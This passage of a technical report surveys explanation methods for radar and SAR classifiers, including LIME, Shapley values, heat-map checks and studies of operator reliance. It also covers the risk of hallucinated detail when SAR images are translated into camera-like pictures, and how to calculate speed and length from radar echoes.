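LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no access to the inside of the model. The software makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores. For a picture, it usually alters a copy by removing whole regions. With three regions there are only eight possible copies:

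| Regions left in the map | Pedestrian score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Body | 3 |
| Limbs | 0 |
| Background | 1 |
| Body and limbs | 9 |
| Body and background | 4 |
| Limbs and background | 1 |
| All three | 10 |

The fit minimises

Σ w(z) × [f(z) − (b + β·z)]² + c‖β‖²,

where z records which regions a copy keeps, f(z) is the model's score, and w(z) is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original. The coefficients β are the attribution, and the last term discourages large ones. Leaving that term out, a fit that counts all eight copies equally gives 6 for the body, 3 for the limbs and 1 for the background. A fit that counts only the original and the three copies with one region missing gives 9, 6 and 1. Neither is a mistake. The engineer chooses how quickly the weight falls with distance, and this choice can double the apparent importance of the limbs.

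Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who cooperated. The players here are the regions. The Shapley value of region i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of regions, S runs over every group of regions that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's score when only S is present. This is the same as adding the regions one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what region i contributes. The body adds 9 points if the limbs are already there and 3 if they are not. Each case occurs in three of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 6. The limbs get 3 and the background 1. These happen to match the equally weighted LIME fit, but with more complicated interactions they need not.

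Shapley values always add up to the difference between the model's score with all regions present and its score with none, here 10. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation. Twenty regions already form more than a million groups, so software such as SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) usually estimates the values.

The choice of method matters on real SAR images too. *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification* (2022) compared several methods and got the best results from integrated gradients and occlusion. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, while occlusion hides one patch of the image at a time. Both methods marked the airstrip in an image of an airport. Grad-CAM did worst on the quantitative measures because it highlighted too many details and missed the main areas.

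### Problems particular to these sensors

The red, green and blue layers of a photograph all describe the same spot, so one heat map can cover all three. Radar inputs often don't align this way. In *Utilizing Explainable AI for improving the Performance of Neural Networks*, Sun, Servadei and colleagues (2022) trained a network to count people in a room from two range-Doppler maps. The macro-Doppler map comes from the chirps of a single frame. The micro-Doppler map combines averages from many successive frames, so it covers a longer time and separates speeds more finely. The same row of pixels therefore represents different speeds in the two maps.

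The network receives the real and imaginary parts of both maps, which makes four layers for each antenna. Grad-CAM would produce one heat map for all four, without showing which layer mattered. SHAP produces a separate map for every layer and every possible answer, so a network choosing among six head counts would have 24 maps per antenna. Sun and colleagues used their SHAP maps to choose which examples to emphasise in retraining, so nobody had to read them under time pressure. For an operator, software could at least add the real and imaginary maps together, since Shapley values are additive and neither part means much to a person on its own.

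LIME and Shapley values also require the software to remove part of the signal, and the result may be an echo that no radar would produce. A real range-Doppler map has some noise in every cell, so a block of exact zeros is unlike anything in the training data. The model's score may then reflect the zeros as well as the missing evidence. In a SAR image, a black patch looks like a shadow or calm water, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, filled the removed regions with weak random noise. No filling is neutral, and *Exploring the Explainability of SAR Target Classification Using Shap Method* examines how SHAP behaves with different fillings.

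Related measurements cause a similar problem for LIME. In *Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management*, Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2025) simulated a radar whose AI agent divides each 2.5-second cycle between following up to five targets and scanning for new ones. The agent receives 16 numbers, including each target's position and tracking cost, which measures how uncertain that position is. Distant targets generally have high costs. But ordinary LIME changes positions and costs independently, so it generates examples of distant targets with implausibly low costs and bases its explanation partly on how the agent responds to them.

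The modified version, DL-LIME, changes only the other 11 numbers and uses a small neural network to predict the five corresponding costs. The average gap between the linear formula's choices and the agent's fell from 2.27 to 1.95, about 14%, while computing time rose from 0.42 to 1.70 seconds per decision. If those gaps are in seconds, like the agent's choices, even the smaller one is very large for a 2.5-second cycle. The DL-LIME formulas also scored slightly higher on the radar task than the agent they were meant to explain, which suggests they were not copying it closely. Replacing impossible inputs with realistic ones is sensible, but this result only weakly supports showing the output to an operator.

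An attribution map can also be correct but too hard to read. At 250,000 samples a second, a 5-millisecond bat call is 1,250 samples long, so a map over the raw recording would mark it with 1,250 thin stripes. The model may have used the call's falling pitch, but nobody could see that in the stripes. *XAI-based Comparison of Input Representations for Audio Event Classification* (2023) notes that such maps are hard to interpret and that people often find the frequency domain easier.

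*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a way to show which frequencies in a recording the model used, without retraining it. The software converts the recording to frequencies and back before passing it to the model. The two conversions cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but the software can calculate the attribution between them and draw it over a spectrogram.

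*Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that starts with a random mask over the spectrogram or a similar picture, then adjusts it to remove as much of the signal as possible while keeping the prediction nearly the same. The software also penalises ragged masks and masks that cover areas with almost no energy. The second penalty makes the result easier to read, but it might hide a quiet area that the model relied on, such as a sudden flattening of an EEG.

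### Did the classifier use the vehicle or the field?

Fraunhofer FHR, a German radar research institute, investigated whether its vehicle classifiers relied on the vehicles themselves. The institute's *Keeping an Eye on artificial Intelligence* describes public radar data from two flights over a field containing ten targets, including tanks, trucks, armoured vehicles and a bulldozer. The researchers trained the networks on data from the first flight and tested them on data from the second. Only the viewing angle changed between flights, so a network could have identified a tank by the tree next to it. The researchers combined the features the networks used into heat maps, which highlighted the vehicles rather than the background.

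*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP*, a later conference paper by Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), makes a stronger claim. They trained a network on MSTAR, a public set of SAR vehicle images from the 1990s, and concluded in their abstract that the network classified only by the target and that clutter, the echo from the surrounding ground, "plays no role".

Other experiments on MSTAR show that this is not true in general. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues (2020) blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow or the background in every test image and ran their network again. There were ten kinds of vehicle, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

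| Parts left visible | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Everything | 98% |
| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
| Background only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

Using only the background, the network recognised 70% of the images of one armoured personnel carrier, the BTR-70, and 97% of the images of a ZIL truck. Belloni and colleagues suggest, however, that the network may default to "ZIL" when it is uncertain. They warn that the black used to fill hidden areas resembles a shadow, so hiding the shadow changes an image less than hiding anything else. The black filling also affects the 34% result for the vehicle alone, because the network had never been trained on images of a vehicle surrounded by black.

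Li and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much the vehicle, shadow and background each contributed to the outputs of eight networks. The background's share ranged from 27% to 50%. It was largest for ConvNeXtTiny, which also had the highest test accuracy, 98.2%. The vehicle contributed only 27% to that network's output. A buyer could not have learned from the accuracy figures that the network relied so heavily on the background.

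The researchers traced part of the problem to the contrast between each vehicle and the ground around it, which was similar in the training and test images of the same vehicle. When they randomised the contrast, the networks relied less on the background, but the larger ones still used the texture of the ground.

The networks in these studies differed, so Fraunhofer's may have depended less on the background. But a large contribution can also be hard to see on a heat map when it is spread over many pixels. In one of Li and colleagues' networks, the vehicle accounted for 45% of the total and the background for 36%. Suppose the vehicle covers 500 pixels and the background 9,000. The average vehicle pixel is then about 22 times as important as the average background pixel. On an ordinary colour scale, an operator would see a bright vehicle against an almost blank background and reasonably conclude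 that the background didn't matter. Printing the total for each region beside the map would correct this.

Highlighted areas beside a vehicle on a heatmap do not always indicate a fault, because the vehicle's shadow records its shape, and echoes that bounce between the vehicle and the ground can reveal its height. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) found that shadows and spots of interference affected the network's decision. It also reports that people find a network's logic harder to follow on SAR images than on ordinary photographs.

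Belloni and colleagues also slid a small black square across the images and mapped how often the network was still correct. Dark areas on these maps are the ones the network relied on most. This is the reverse of a typical heat map, which can confuse people.

Heat maps have been more clearly useful to developers, who have time to compare many cases. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) describes a volcano project in which researchers used Grad-CAM and found that signals from slopes and salt lakes were causing misclassifications. The review also calls the use of explanation methods on SAR data "exploratory at best".

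### Naming the reflectors

A heat map shows where the model found something but not what it found. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR*, try to build that explanation into the classifier. Radar engineers can approximate a vehicle's echo as a sum of simple reflectors, such as a cylinder, an edge, or a trihedral (the inside corner where three plates meet). The method fits these reflectors to the image, groups them into at most eight physical types, and then trains the network to split its internal features into parts that match the groups. The final layer uses a weighted sum of these parts to produce the answer.

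This is close to what Sheh and Monteath call an introspective explanation, because it shows the parts that produced the answer. An operator could learn that a classification depended mainly on corner reflectors, which a heat map would not reveal.

However, the names may be less certain than they look. The model separates some types mainly by how the echo's strength changes with frequency. A radar that works near 9.6 gigahertz and resolves 30 cm, like the one that collected the MSTAR data, covers a band of only about 0.5 gigahertz. Under the model's formula, a trihedral's echo is about 5% stronger at one end of that band than at the other, while a sphere's stays constant. Noise could easily obscure such a small difference. The network's internal parts also match the reflectors only approximately, so an operator who saw only the word "trihedral" on a screen would not see either source of uncertainty.

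### Playing back the part that mattered

For sound-like signals, the software can return the influential part as a recording. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) describes a method for this called L-MAC. A second network, the decoder, uses the classifier's internal activity to produce a mask over the spectrogram. The researchers trained the decoder so that the classifier would confidently give the same answer for the part inside the mask but not for the part outside. The software then turns the masked spectrogram back into sound, using the phase of the original recording.

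Many audio classifiers work on a compressed spectrogram that software cannot turn back into the original sound. L-MAC avoids this problem by masking the full spectrogram, whatever form of input the classifier receives.

Fifteen people rated L-MAC's output from 0 to 100 for sound quality and for how well it matched the sound the classifier had named. On mixtures of two sounds, it averaged 64, against 51 for an earlier method. Extra training to make the output more pleasant raised the average to 67 but made the output less faithful to the model. The share of mixtures for which the masked sound increased the classifier's confidence fell from 61% to 46%. Choosing a display based on people's preferences would therefore have favoured the less faithful version.

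The masked sound can also be incomplete. When the researchers gave it back to the classifier, it gave its original answer for 81% of the mixtures but for only 42% of single sounds in background noise. An operator who heard a clean excerpt would not know that the classifier might classify it differently. A button to play the full recording would help, since the excerpt leaves out any sounds that might point to another cause.

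These were everyday sounds that people can hear. For a gas leak or a bat, software would still have to lower the pitch of the excerpt, and each method of doing so loses something.

### Checking the map against the model

One way to check a highlight is to delete that part of the signal and measure how far the model's output falls. In the pedestrian example, removing the body cuts the score from 10 to 1. The check also needs a comparison with deleting a random patch of the same size. If that lowers the score as much, the highlight is weak evidence of what the model used.

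Frehr and colleagues run this test over the whole map. They remove the most important features first, continue until 99% are gone, and plot the output at each step. If the map is faithful, the output should fall steeply at the start. They also start with no features and add them back in the same order. On two sets of real recordings, no method scored best on every measure, which included faithfulness, simplicity, smoothness and robustness.

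Deletion has the same weakness as LIME, since the output may fall just because the altered signal looks strange. One remedy is to delete the highlighted parts from the training recordings too and train a new classifier on what remains. Paissan and colleagues did this and found that accuracy fell faster than after random deletions. Because the new classifier is a different model, this test shows that the highlighted parts contained useful information but not that the original model used it.

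The other check is to replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and draw the map again. A model with random weights has learned nothing, so its map should look different. L-MAC's maps changed quickly as Paissan and colleagues randomised more layers. The Grad-CAM maps stayed almost the same, so they must have depended mostly on the recording and very little on what the classifier had learned.

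This matters for the vehicle heat maps because a vehicle is usually the brightest thing in its SAR image, so a method that only traced strong echoes would also highlight the vehicle. The Grad-CAM result comes from one sound classifier and may not apply to Fraunhofer's networks. Even so, a heat map that highlights the target is not good evidence of what a model used until it has passed this check. The engineers can run both checks before the display enters service, so neither takes any of the operator's time.

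### Heat maps in front of inspectors and radiologists

A heat map that accurately shows what the model used may still not help people make better decisions. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested this in two randomised experiments with professionals, reported in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In the first, 48 Siemens factory workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. In the second, 113 American radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which were present in seven. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100, and about half also saw a heat map. The table below gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty cases people caught and the share of sound cases they passed.

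| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

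In the factory study, workers with heat maps did better on every measure than those without them, and took no longer. Nearly three-quarters of the workers with heat maps also beat the AI working alone.

The radiologists' results are more mixed. Their balanced accuracy rose because they raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more lesions. They raised fewer false alarms because they followed the AI more often when it was right, but they also followed it more often when it was wrong. Overreliance, the share of wrong AI answers that people repeat, rose from 42.3% without the heat map to 49.2% with it, whereas among the factory workers it fell from 13.6% to 3.1%. Senoner and colleagues attribute the overall benefit partly to people with heat maps being more likely to overrule wrong answers, but this was true only in the factory.

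Both overreliance figures depend on very few images. The reported accuracy for the AI alone implies that it made five mistakes in each experiment, missing two cases and raising three false alarms. The radiologists' overreliance rose by about a third of an image per person, and the main results give no significance test for this rise. It is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that heat maps mislead doctors. The workers' improvement was statistically significant despite the small number of mistakes.

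Senoner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explanations raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest the gain was small because participants also saw deliberately biased explanations and may have lost trust in the AI.

The factory task also suited heat maps unusually well. The maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, and a worker could look there and see that a component was missing. A harbour controller who looks at a highlighted radar echo may still not know what it is. Workers in both groups could also compare the board with a picture of a faultless one. The nearest equivalent for the controller would be to see the same patch of water on earlier turns of the antenna, shown next to the highlighted echo.

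## Translating radar images into camera-like images

A highlighted echo is little help to someone who can't read radar images. Learned translation uses a trained model to turn one kind of measurement into another, in this case a synthetic aperture radar (SAR) image into a picture that looks like an aerial photograph. A reliable translation would be valuable at night or under cloud, when a camera records nothing useful. In *Translating SAR to Optical Images for Assisted Interpretation*, Fu, Xu and Jin (2019) hoped that translation would let people with no knowledge of radar understand SAR images.

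A translation, unlike a rendering, gives the operator no known rule connecting the radar values to the colours on the screen. The model supplies colours, textures and sometimes whole objects. Hallucinated detail, which the measurement doesn't support, can look exactly like the rest of the picture.

### How a model learns to translate

The usual training data are pairs of images, one from a radar and one from a camera, that show the same ground. Fu and colleagues matched radar images from a Chinese satellite and a NASA aircraft with Google Maps photographs and cut them into patches of 256 by 256 pixels. They then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two competing networks. The translator turns a radar patch into a colour picture, and the discriminator estimates whether a picture is a real photograph. Training adjusts the translator to minimise

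L = L_GAN + 20 × L₁,

where L_GAN is small when the discriminator classifies the translation as real, and L₁ is the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true photograph. The first term favours pictures that look real, while the second favours pictures that are right.

These goals can conflict. When Fu and colleagues replaced single-polarisation radar images with fully polarised ones, the translations' Fréchet inception distance (FID) fell by a fifth, so as a group they looked more like real photographs. But their average pixel error rose by a fifth. FID compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, not each translation with the photograph of the same place, so shuffling the translations among locations would not change it.

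Some GANs, such as CycleGAN, learn from a set of radar images and a separate set of photographs, without matched pairs. A second network must be able to turn each translation back into the original radar image. Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, warned that when such methods are used on medical scans, a translated scan may gain or lose signs of disease if the training images include too many or too few sick patients. They advised doctors not to interpret translated scans directly. By the same logic, a model that learned from photographs of crowded harbours could add boats to an image of an empty one.

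Many newer systems use diffusion models. During training, software adds random noise to a real photograph, and the network learns to predict that noise using the radar image as a guide. To translate a new radar image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. *C-DiffSET* (Do, Lee and Kim, 2024) used 50 steps and took 3.3 seconds to produce a 512-by-512-pixel image. Pix2Pix, a widely used GAN, took 0.06 seconds. *ContraFM-S2O* (2026) proposes a faster model that needs one step.

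Matched pairs of radar and camera images are scarce, so Do and colleagues started from Stable Diffusion, a general image generator already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures. Pictures unrelated to radar therefore influence what their model generates.

The training pairs can be misleading because the radar and camera images are usually taken at different times. Do and colleagues show ships that appear in only one image of a pair. A model trained on such pairs could learn to erase a ship that the radar detected, or to add one where it detected nothing. Rosario and Noever (2024), in *Electrooptical Image Synthesis from SAR Imagery Using Generative Adversarial Networks*, used only pairs taken within a day of each other, but these can still differ because a ship can leave a harbour in an hour.

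### Many scenes fit one radar image

Better training data would solve only part of the problem. *SAR-to-RGB Translation with Latent Diffusion for Earth Observation* (2025) notes that SAR captures structure and texture but not which colours a surface reflects. A red roof and a grey roof of the same shape and material can produce the same echo. A smooth dark patch in the radar image could be a pond or a car park. The image narrows down the possible scenes but still leaves many, and the model outputs only one of them.

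Suppose 60% of the fields that return the same radar echo hold dark crops, with a brightness of 0.3, and the other 40% hold pale stubble, with a brightness of 0.7. A model that minimises squared error gives the average, 0.46, which matches neither. A model that minimises absolute error gives 0.3 every time, so stubble never appears. An ideal diffusion model would produce dark crops in 60% of its samples and stubble in 40%. Each sample would look convincing, but the operator couldn't tell from it whether the field actually holds crops or stubble.

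*COP-GEN* (Espinosa, Gmelich Meijling and colleagues, 2026) describes the first of these failures in models that give one fixed output for each input. Their outputs drift towards the average of all the scenes that fit the input. A discriminator discourages these blurry averages, but it does so by pushing the model to produce something specific.

The model has to fill in more of the image when its input contains less information. In *Synthesizing Optical and SAR Imagery From Land Cover Maps*, a generator that received only coarse land cover maps had to place the buildings and roads itself. Adding SAR to the input brought the street layouts closer to the real ones. The radar constrains the image, but the model fills in the rest with what is typical. This is a problem for operators, who are often looking for something unusual, such as an airstrip in a forest or a boat outside the shipping lane.

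### Checking the added detail against the radar

In *SAR-TopoGuard*, Sarkar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tried to catch hallucinated detail after translation, without changing the translator. Their software produces five candidate pictures from each radar image, selects one, and fades its fine detail where the radar shows no edges. A GAN produces different candidates through Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers on each run, while a diffusion model starts from different noise each time.

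To choose between candidates, the software first calculates a hallucination-frequency index (HFI), the share of a picture's edge energy that lies where the radar shows little structure:

HFI = Σ M × g(Y) / Σ g(Y), with M = exp(−10 × g(X)).

Here g(Y) is how sharply the brightness changes at each pixel of the candidate, and g(X) is the same quantity for the radar image, capped at 0.3 so that single bright specks don't count as strong evidence. The weight M is 1 where the radar image is flat and falls to 0.05 at its strongest edges. A candidate with 60 units of edge energy over flat radar and 40 over the strongest radar edges has an index of (60 × 1 + 40 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.62.

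The software also smooths both edge maps over blocks of three by three pixels and calculates the correlation between them. Each candidate's total score is this correlation minus five times the HFI, and the software selects the candidate with the highest score.

The last step, the gate, splits the winning picture into a blurred version and the fine detail that the blur removed. It then adds the detail back in proportion to

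m = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × (g(X) − 0.1))).

Where the radar has a strong edge, m is close to 1 and the detail stays. But where the radar is perfectly flat, the formula gives an m of 0.38, so the gate weakens unsupported detail without removing it. The blur is also only about one 10 m pixel wide, so an invented pond 200 m across would pass through almost unchanged.

Sarkar and colleagues trained three kinds of GAN on 5,000 pairs of patches from 20 autumn scenes, each patch 2.56 km on a side. They tested the models on scenes not used in training. This matters because neighbouring patches of one landscape look alike, so a model can score well on a patch if it was trained on an adjacent one. The table gives their results for Pix2Pix, averaged over three training runs. Edge precision is the share of edge pixels in the translation that coincide with edges in the real photograph, and edge recall is the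 share of the photograph's edge pixels that the translation reproduces.

| Test images | PSNR before | Gain | Edge precision | Edge recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, 500 patches from 6 scenes | 11.36 dB | 0.060 dB | 0.267 → 0.268 | 0.304 → 0.294 |
| Summer, 500 patches from 1 scene | 10.43 dB | 0.012 dB | 0.146 → 0.148 | 0.299 → 0.289 |
| Winter, 200 patches from 31 scenes | 13.10 dB | 0.077 dB | 0.129 → 0.130 | 0.309 → 0.297 |

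PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measures in decibels how closely the translated image matches the real photograph, and higher is better. A PSNR of 11.4 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 10^(−11.4/20), or about 27% of the full range from black to white. A plain grey rectangle would be off by 29% from a picture whose brightness was spread evenly over that range. The comparison is rough because few real scenes are that evenly spread, but the translation was clearly poor even before the gain. The gain of 0.06 dB reduces the error by about 0.2 percentage points.

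The edges are no better. In the autumn translations, 27% of edge pixels coincide with an edge in the photograph. The test is strict, since an edge one pixel out of place counts as wrong. But the paper gives no score for randomly placed edges, so it is hard to tell how far above chance 27% is.

Sarkar and colleagues describe the loss of recall as an intended trade-off for higher precision, but the loss is large for the precision gained. For every 1,000 edge pixels in the photograph, the original translation has about 1,140, of which 304 are in the right place. After filtering, it has about 1,100, of which 294 are in the right place. The software therefore removed roughly 40 edge pixels, including about 10 that were in the right place. These figures are approximate because they come from averages over many images, but they suggest that the edge pixels the software removed were almost as likely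 to be correct as those it kept.

The index measures whether the radar supports a detail, which is useful but doesn't establish whether the detail exists. The border between two crops can be obvious in a photograph and invisible to radar, so a flat patch of radar doesn't prove that an edge is false. Speckle also creates edges in the radar image, which can make invented texture look supported.

The method is at least fast. Five runs of Pix2Pix take 20 milliseconds per patch on a powerful graphics processor, and the checks add only 0.4 milliseconds. At that rate, a 100 km by 100 km square would take about half a minute. Sarkar and colleagues call the gains small, below 0.1 dB for all the GANs, and do not claim state-of-the-art translation. They chose the settings using an earlier sample but did not keep the list of its patches, so some of the summer images may have influenced the settings.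 The winter images came from a separate dataset, so they could not have influenced them.

### Do confidence maps measure truth?

Rosario and Noever have proposed showing the operator which parts of a translation to trust. They pass the finished picture back through the discriminator and overlay its output as a heat map. Red marks areas the discriminator rates as probably real, and blue marks areas it rates as probably generated.

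This map measures plausibility. The discriminator learned what photographs look like, so it gives a realistic road a high rating whether or not there is a road on the ground, and it might give a low rating to an unusual object that the translator rendered correctly. The discriminator is a particularly weak check on this translator because training adjusted the translator specifically to produce pictures that the discriminator would rate highly.

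Rosario and Noever add a second, more relevant score. A separate network, trained on 7,520 pairs of SAR and optical images, estimates how well the translation matches the radar image. Two translations scored 71% and 76%, and the real photograph scored 89%. These scores aren't probabilities that an image is correct. An operator who read them that way would conclude that the real photograph had an 11% chance of being wrong. Each score also covers the whole image, so an operator can't use it to tell which building might be invented.

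Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, bring uncertainty into the training of a diffusion model. At each point, the network outputs a confidence value c along with its prediction of the noise. In its simplest form, the loss at that point is

½ × e² × c − log c,

where e is the error of the prediction. Low confidence reduces the penalty for a mistake, but the second term makes low confidence costly in itself. For a given error, the loss is smallest when c = 2/e², so the network learns to output high confidence where its errors are usually small. The noise covers a real photograph, so this map has a link to the truth that a discriminator's map lacks.

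The link is weaker in use than in training. Lee and colleagues show a confidence map made during training, halfway through denoising, when the network's input still includes a noisy copy of the real photograph. An operator has no such photograph, so a map made at the same stage would show confidence in the model's own half-finished picture. *C-DiffSET*, by Do and colleagues, uses a similar loss but discards the confidence values when translating new images.

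It is also uncertain whether this kind of training reduces hallucinated detail. Lee and colleagues say it does so significantly, but none of their published comparisons removes only the uncertainty term. Do and colleagues tested their version separately and found gains of 0.15 to 0.73 dB on three datasets, larger than the gains from applying SAR-TopoGuard's filter to GANs.

OSCAR's overall results again show that realism and accuracy do not always improve together. On one dataset of European landscapes, its FID was 33% lower than the best rival's, but its structural similarity to the true photographs (1 for identical images) rose only from 0.354 to 0.356. On a global dataset, structural similarity rose much more, from 0.255 to 0.363. However, Lee and colleagues split the images randomly between training and testing, so neighbouring patches of the same landscape could have been in both sets.

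An uncertainty map would need to be calibrated against real errors to show how accurate an image is. *Deep priors for satellite image restoration with accurate uncertainties* (2024) describes a way to do this for blurred and noisy satellite photographs. The researchers set aside images whose correct versions they know and measure how large the errors are at each level of predicted uncertainty. They can then give a bound on the error at each pixel. For a radar image translated into a camera-like one, the map's legend could read "nine in ten pixels of this shade were within 30 grey levels of the photograph", which an operator could use. The bound would hold only for landscapes and seasons like those in the calibration set. It would also cover only brightness, so a boat could be missing from an image in which nearly every pixel is within its bound.

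A good average score cannot replace such a map. *UnCRtainTS* (2023), which reconstructs the ground beneath clouds in satellite photographs, notes that average quality scores reveal little about how reliable a particular image or pixel is.

### Rules for showing a translation

When operators see a translation, the radar image should stay next to it. They can then easily question an edge in the translation that has nothing at the same place in the radar image. However, the people who most need a translation can't read the radar image, so they may get little from the comparison. Because of layover, a linked cursor could also miss the top of a tall building by tens of metres. A recent, dated photograph would help too.

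Showing several samples can reveal which details the model made up, since an invented road may appear in one sample and not in the next. This works only if the samples can differ. The dropout candidates in SAR-TopoGuard were nearly identical, with PSNR values only 0.06 to 0.08 dB apart, although all were far from the real photograph. An operator who saw five matching pictures would understandably mistake their agreement for confirmation. The diffusion samples were 1.2 to 1.3 dB apart, so they are more likely to expose invented details.

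But samples can vary too much. Espinosa and colleagues compared images generated from elevation and land cover, rather than SAR, with 16 real images at each of 489 places. Judged by average colour, the range of their model's samples covered 90% of the real images, compared with 2.8% for a rival model whose samples were all much alike. However, only 29% of their model's samples fell within the range of the real images. Much of the variation came from light, haze and season, which could distract someone looking for a bridge. If samples disagree about a detail, that is a good reason to doubt it, but agreement is only weak evidence that the detail exists. Generating five samples with a model as slow as C-DiffSET would also take 16 seconds, a large part of a deadline like the harbour controller's 41 seconds.

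Software can mark doubtful detail by shading edges in the generated picture where the radar image is flat, using the same weight M as SAR-TopoGuard. Sarkar and colleagues used M only to score pictures, so nobody knows how people would respond to the shading. The shading would miss invented detail that coincides with speckle, and it would mark some real field boundaries as doubtful. Viewers might also assume that the unshaded parts came from a camera. The whole picture therefore needs a permanent label such as "generated from radar", whatever else the software marks.

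Operators are unlikely to manage without such a label. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that analysts initially distinguished AI-generated images from real photographs no better than the general public, but improved after a short training session. However, the test measured whether analysts could recognize generated images. An operator looking at a translation already knows it is generated and has the harder task of finding which parts are wrong.

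The rule with the strongest support is never to measure from a translation. Even in their early, optimistic paper, Fu and colleagues warned that their half-metre images might not capture the shape of tall buildings accurately. Sarkar and colleagues looked for distinctive points that software could match to align each translation with the real photograph, and found on average fewer than one match per patch. The rule should also cover counting, because ships can vanish from the training pairs. A designer can enforce it by making the measuring tool work only on the radar image.

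All these rules rest on measurements of images, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether analysts make better decisions with a SAR translation than with the radar image alone. Rosario and Noever say that their heat maps and scores help build users' trust but report no test with users. If the maps mainly reflect plausibility, greater trust could make decisions worse.

### The classifier may never have used the picture

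Even a perfect translation, like a rendering, may not show what the classifier used. In many systems, the classifier processes the radar data and a separately trained model produces the picture. If the classifier reports a ship because of one bright point, the translator might smooth that point away as speckle, and the operator would see open water and reject a correct report. Or the translator might draw a ship because ships are common near quays, which would seem to confirm the report even if the classifier had relied on interference.

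Some designs connect the picture and the conclusion more closely by using land-cover information to generate the picture. OSCAR identifies up to two types of land cover in the radar image and uses their names as a text prompt. *Bridging Modalities and Tasks* (2026) uses a land-cover map to guide the translation. If the system mistakes a marsh for a meadow, the picture will probably show a convincing meadow, so it would not give an operator an independent check on the label.

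In other systems, a detector built for ordinary photographs runs on the translated image itself. A heat map over that image could accurately show what the detector relied on and still highlight a ship that the translator added. Written descriptions carry the same risk. *GeoNLI* (2026), a language system for satellite images, includes a SAR-to-optical translator, and any sentence based on the translator's output could describe something that the radar never recorded.

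## Describing the evidence in words and physical quantities

An operator who can't read a radar image still knows roughly how long a fishing boat is, how fast people walk and where the harbour's buoys are. Software can describe an echo by its length, speed or heading, and the operator can compare these figures with what they know. If a fixed formula calculates each figure from the signal, the figure is a rendering, like a spectrogram. A language model produces sentences by a very different process, though they may look similar on the screen.

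### Calculating the quantities

Ott, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How to Talk to Your Classifier*, use a small indoor radar that works at 60 gigahertz and sends 64 chirps per frame, one every 391 microseconds. Its Doppler measurement separates speeds 0.1 metres per second apart. The highest speed it can measure is

v_max = c / (4 f₀ t_c) = 3.2 m/s,

where f₀ is the frequency and t_c is the time per chirp. Above this limit, the phase of the echo changes by more than half a cycle between chirps and the calculation wraps round. Someone running towards the radar at 4 metres per second would appear to be moving away at 2.4. A margin of ±0.1 does not cover this kind of mistake, so the display should also state the range of speeds the radar can measure.

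The harbour antenna sweeps past a boat in about 5 milliseconds, long enough to separate speeds only about 3 metres per second apart. It can't tell a moored boat from a drifting one this way. Following the echo's position over many turns works better. Suppose each turn gives the position with a typical error σ of 1.5 m in distance and 4 m sideways. If the errors are independent, a straight line through N positions, Δt seconds apart, has a typical speed error of

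σ_v = σ / (Δt × √(N(N² − 1)/12)).

Twenty turns give errors of 0.02 metres per second along the beam and 0.05 across it. With five turns, the errors grow to 0.16 and 0.42.

The direction of the line is the boat's direction of travel. For a boat moving along the beam at 0.5 metres per second, the error in this direction is about 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees. A boat that is barely moving has no meaningful direction of travel, so the display should leave that field blank.

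Software estimates length by counting the distance cells that the echo fills. Each cell is c/(2B) deep, where c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth, so a bandwidth of 50 megahertz gives 3 m cells. A 5 m boat pointing at the antenna fills about two cells, but the same boat side-on fills only one. The beam is too wide to measure the boat's size across it. The software can therefore report only the length along the beam, and the boat may be longer.

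Software can also count strong reflectors, meaning peaks above a set threshold and at least one cell apart. The harbour radar would find one or two on a small boat. A SAR image with 30 cm resolution could show many more on a tank. The count depends on the threshold, and also on the viewing angle, because reflectors within one cell can cancel each other out.

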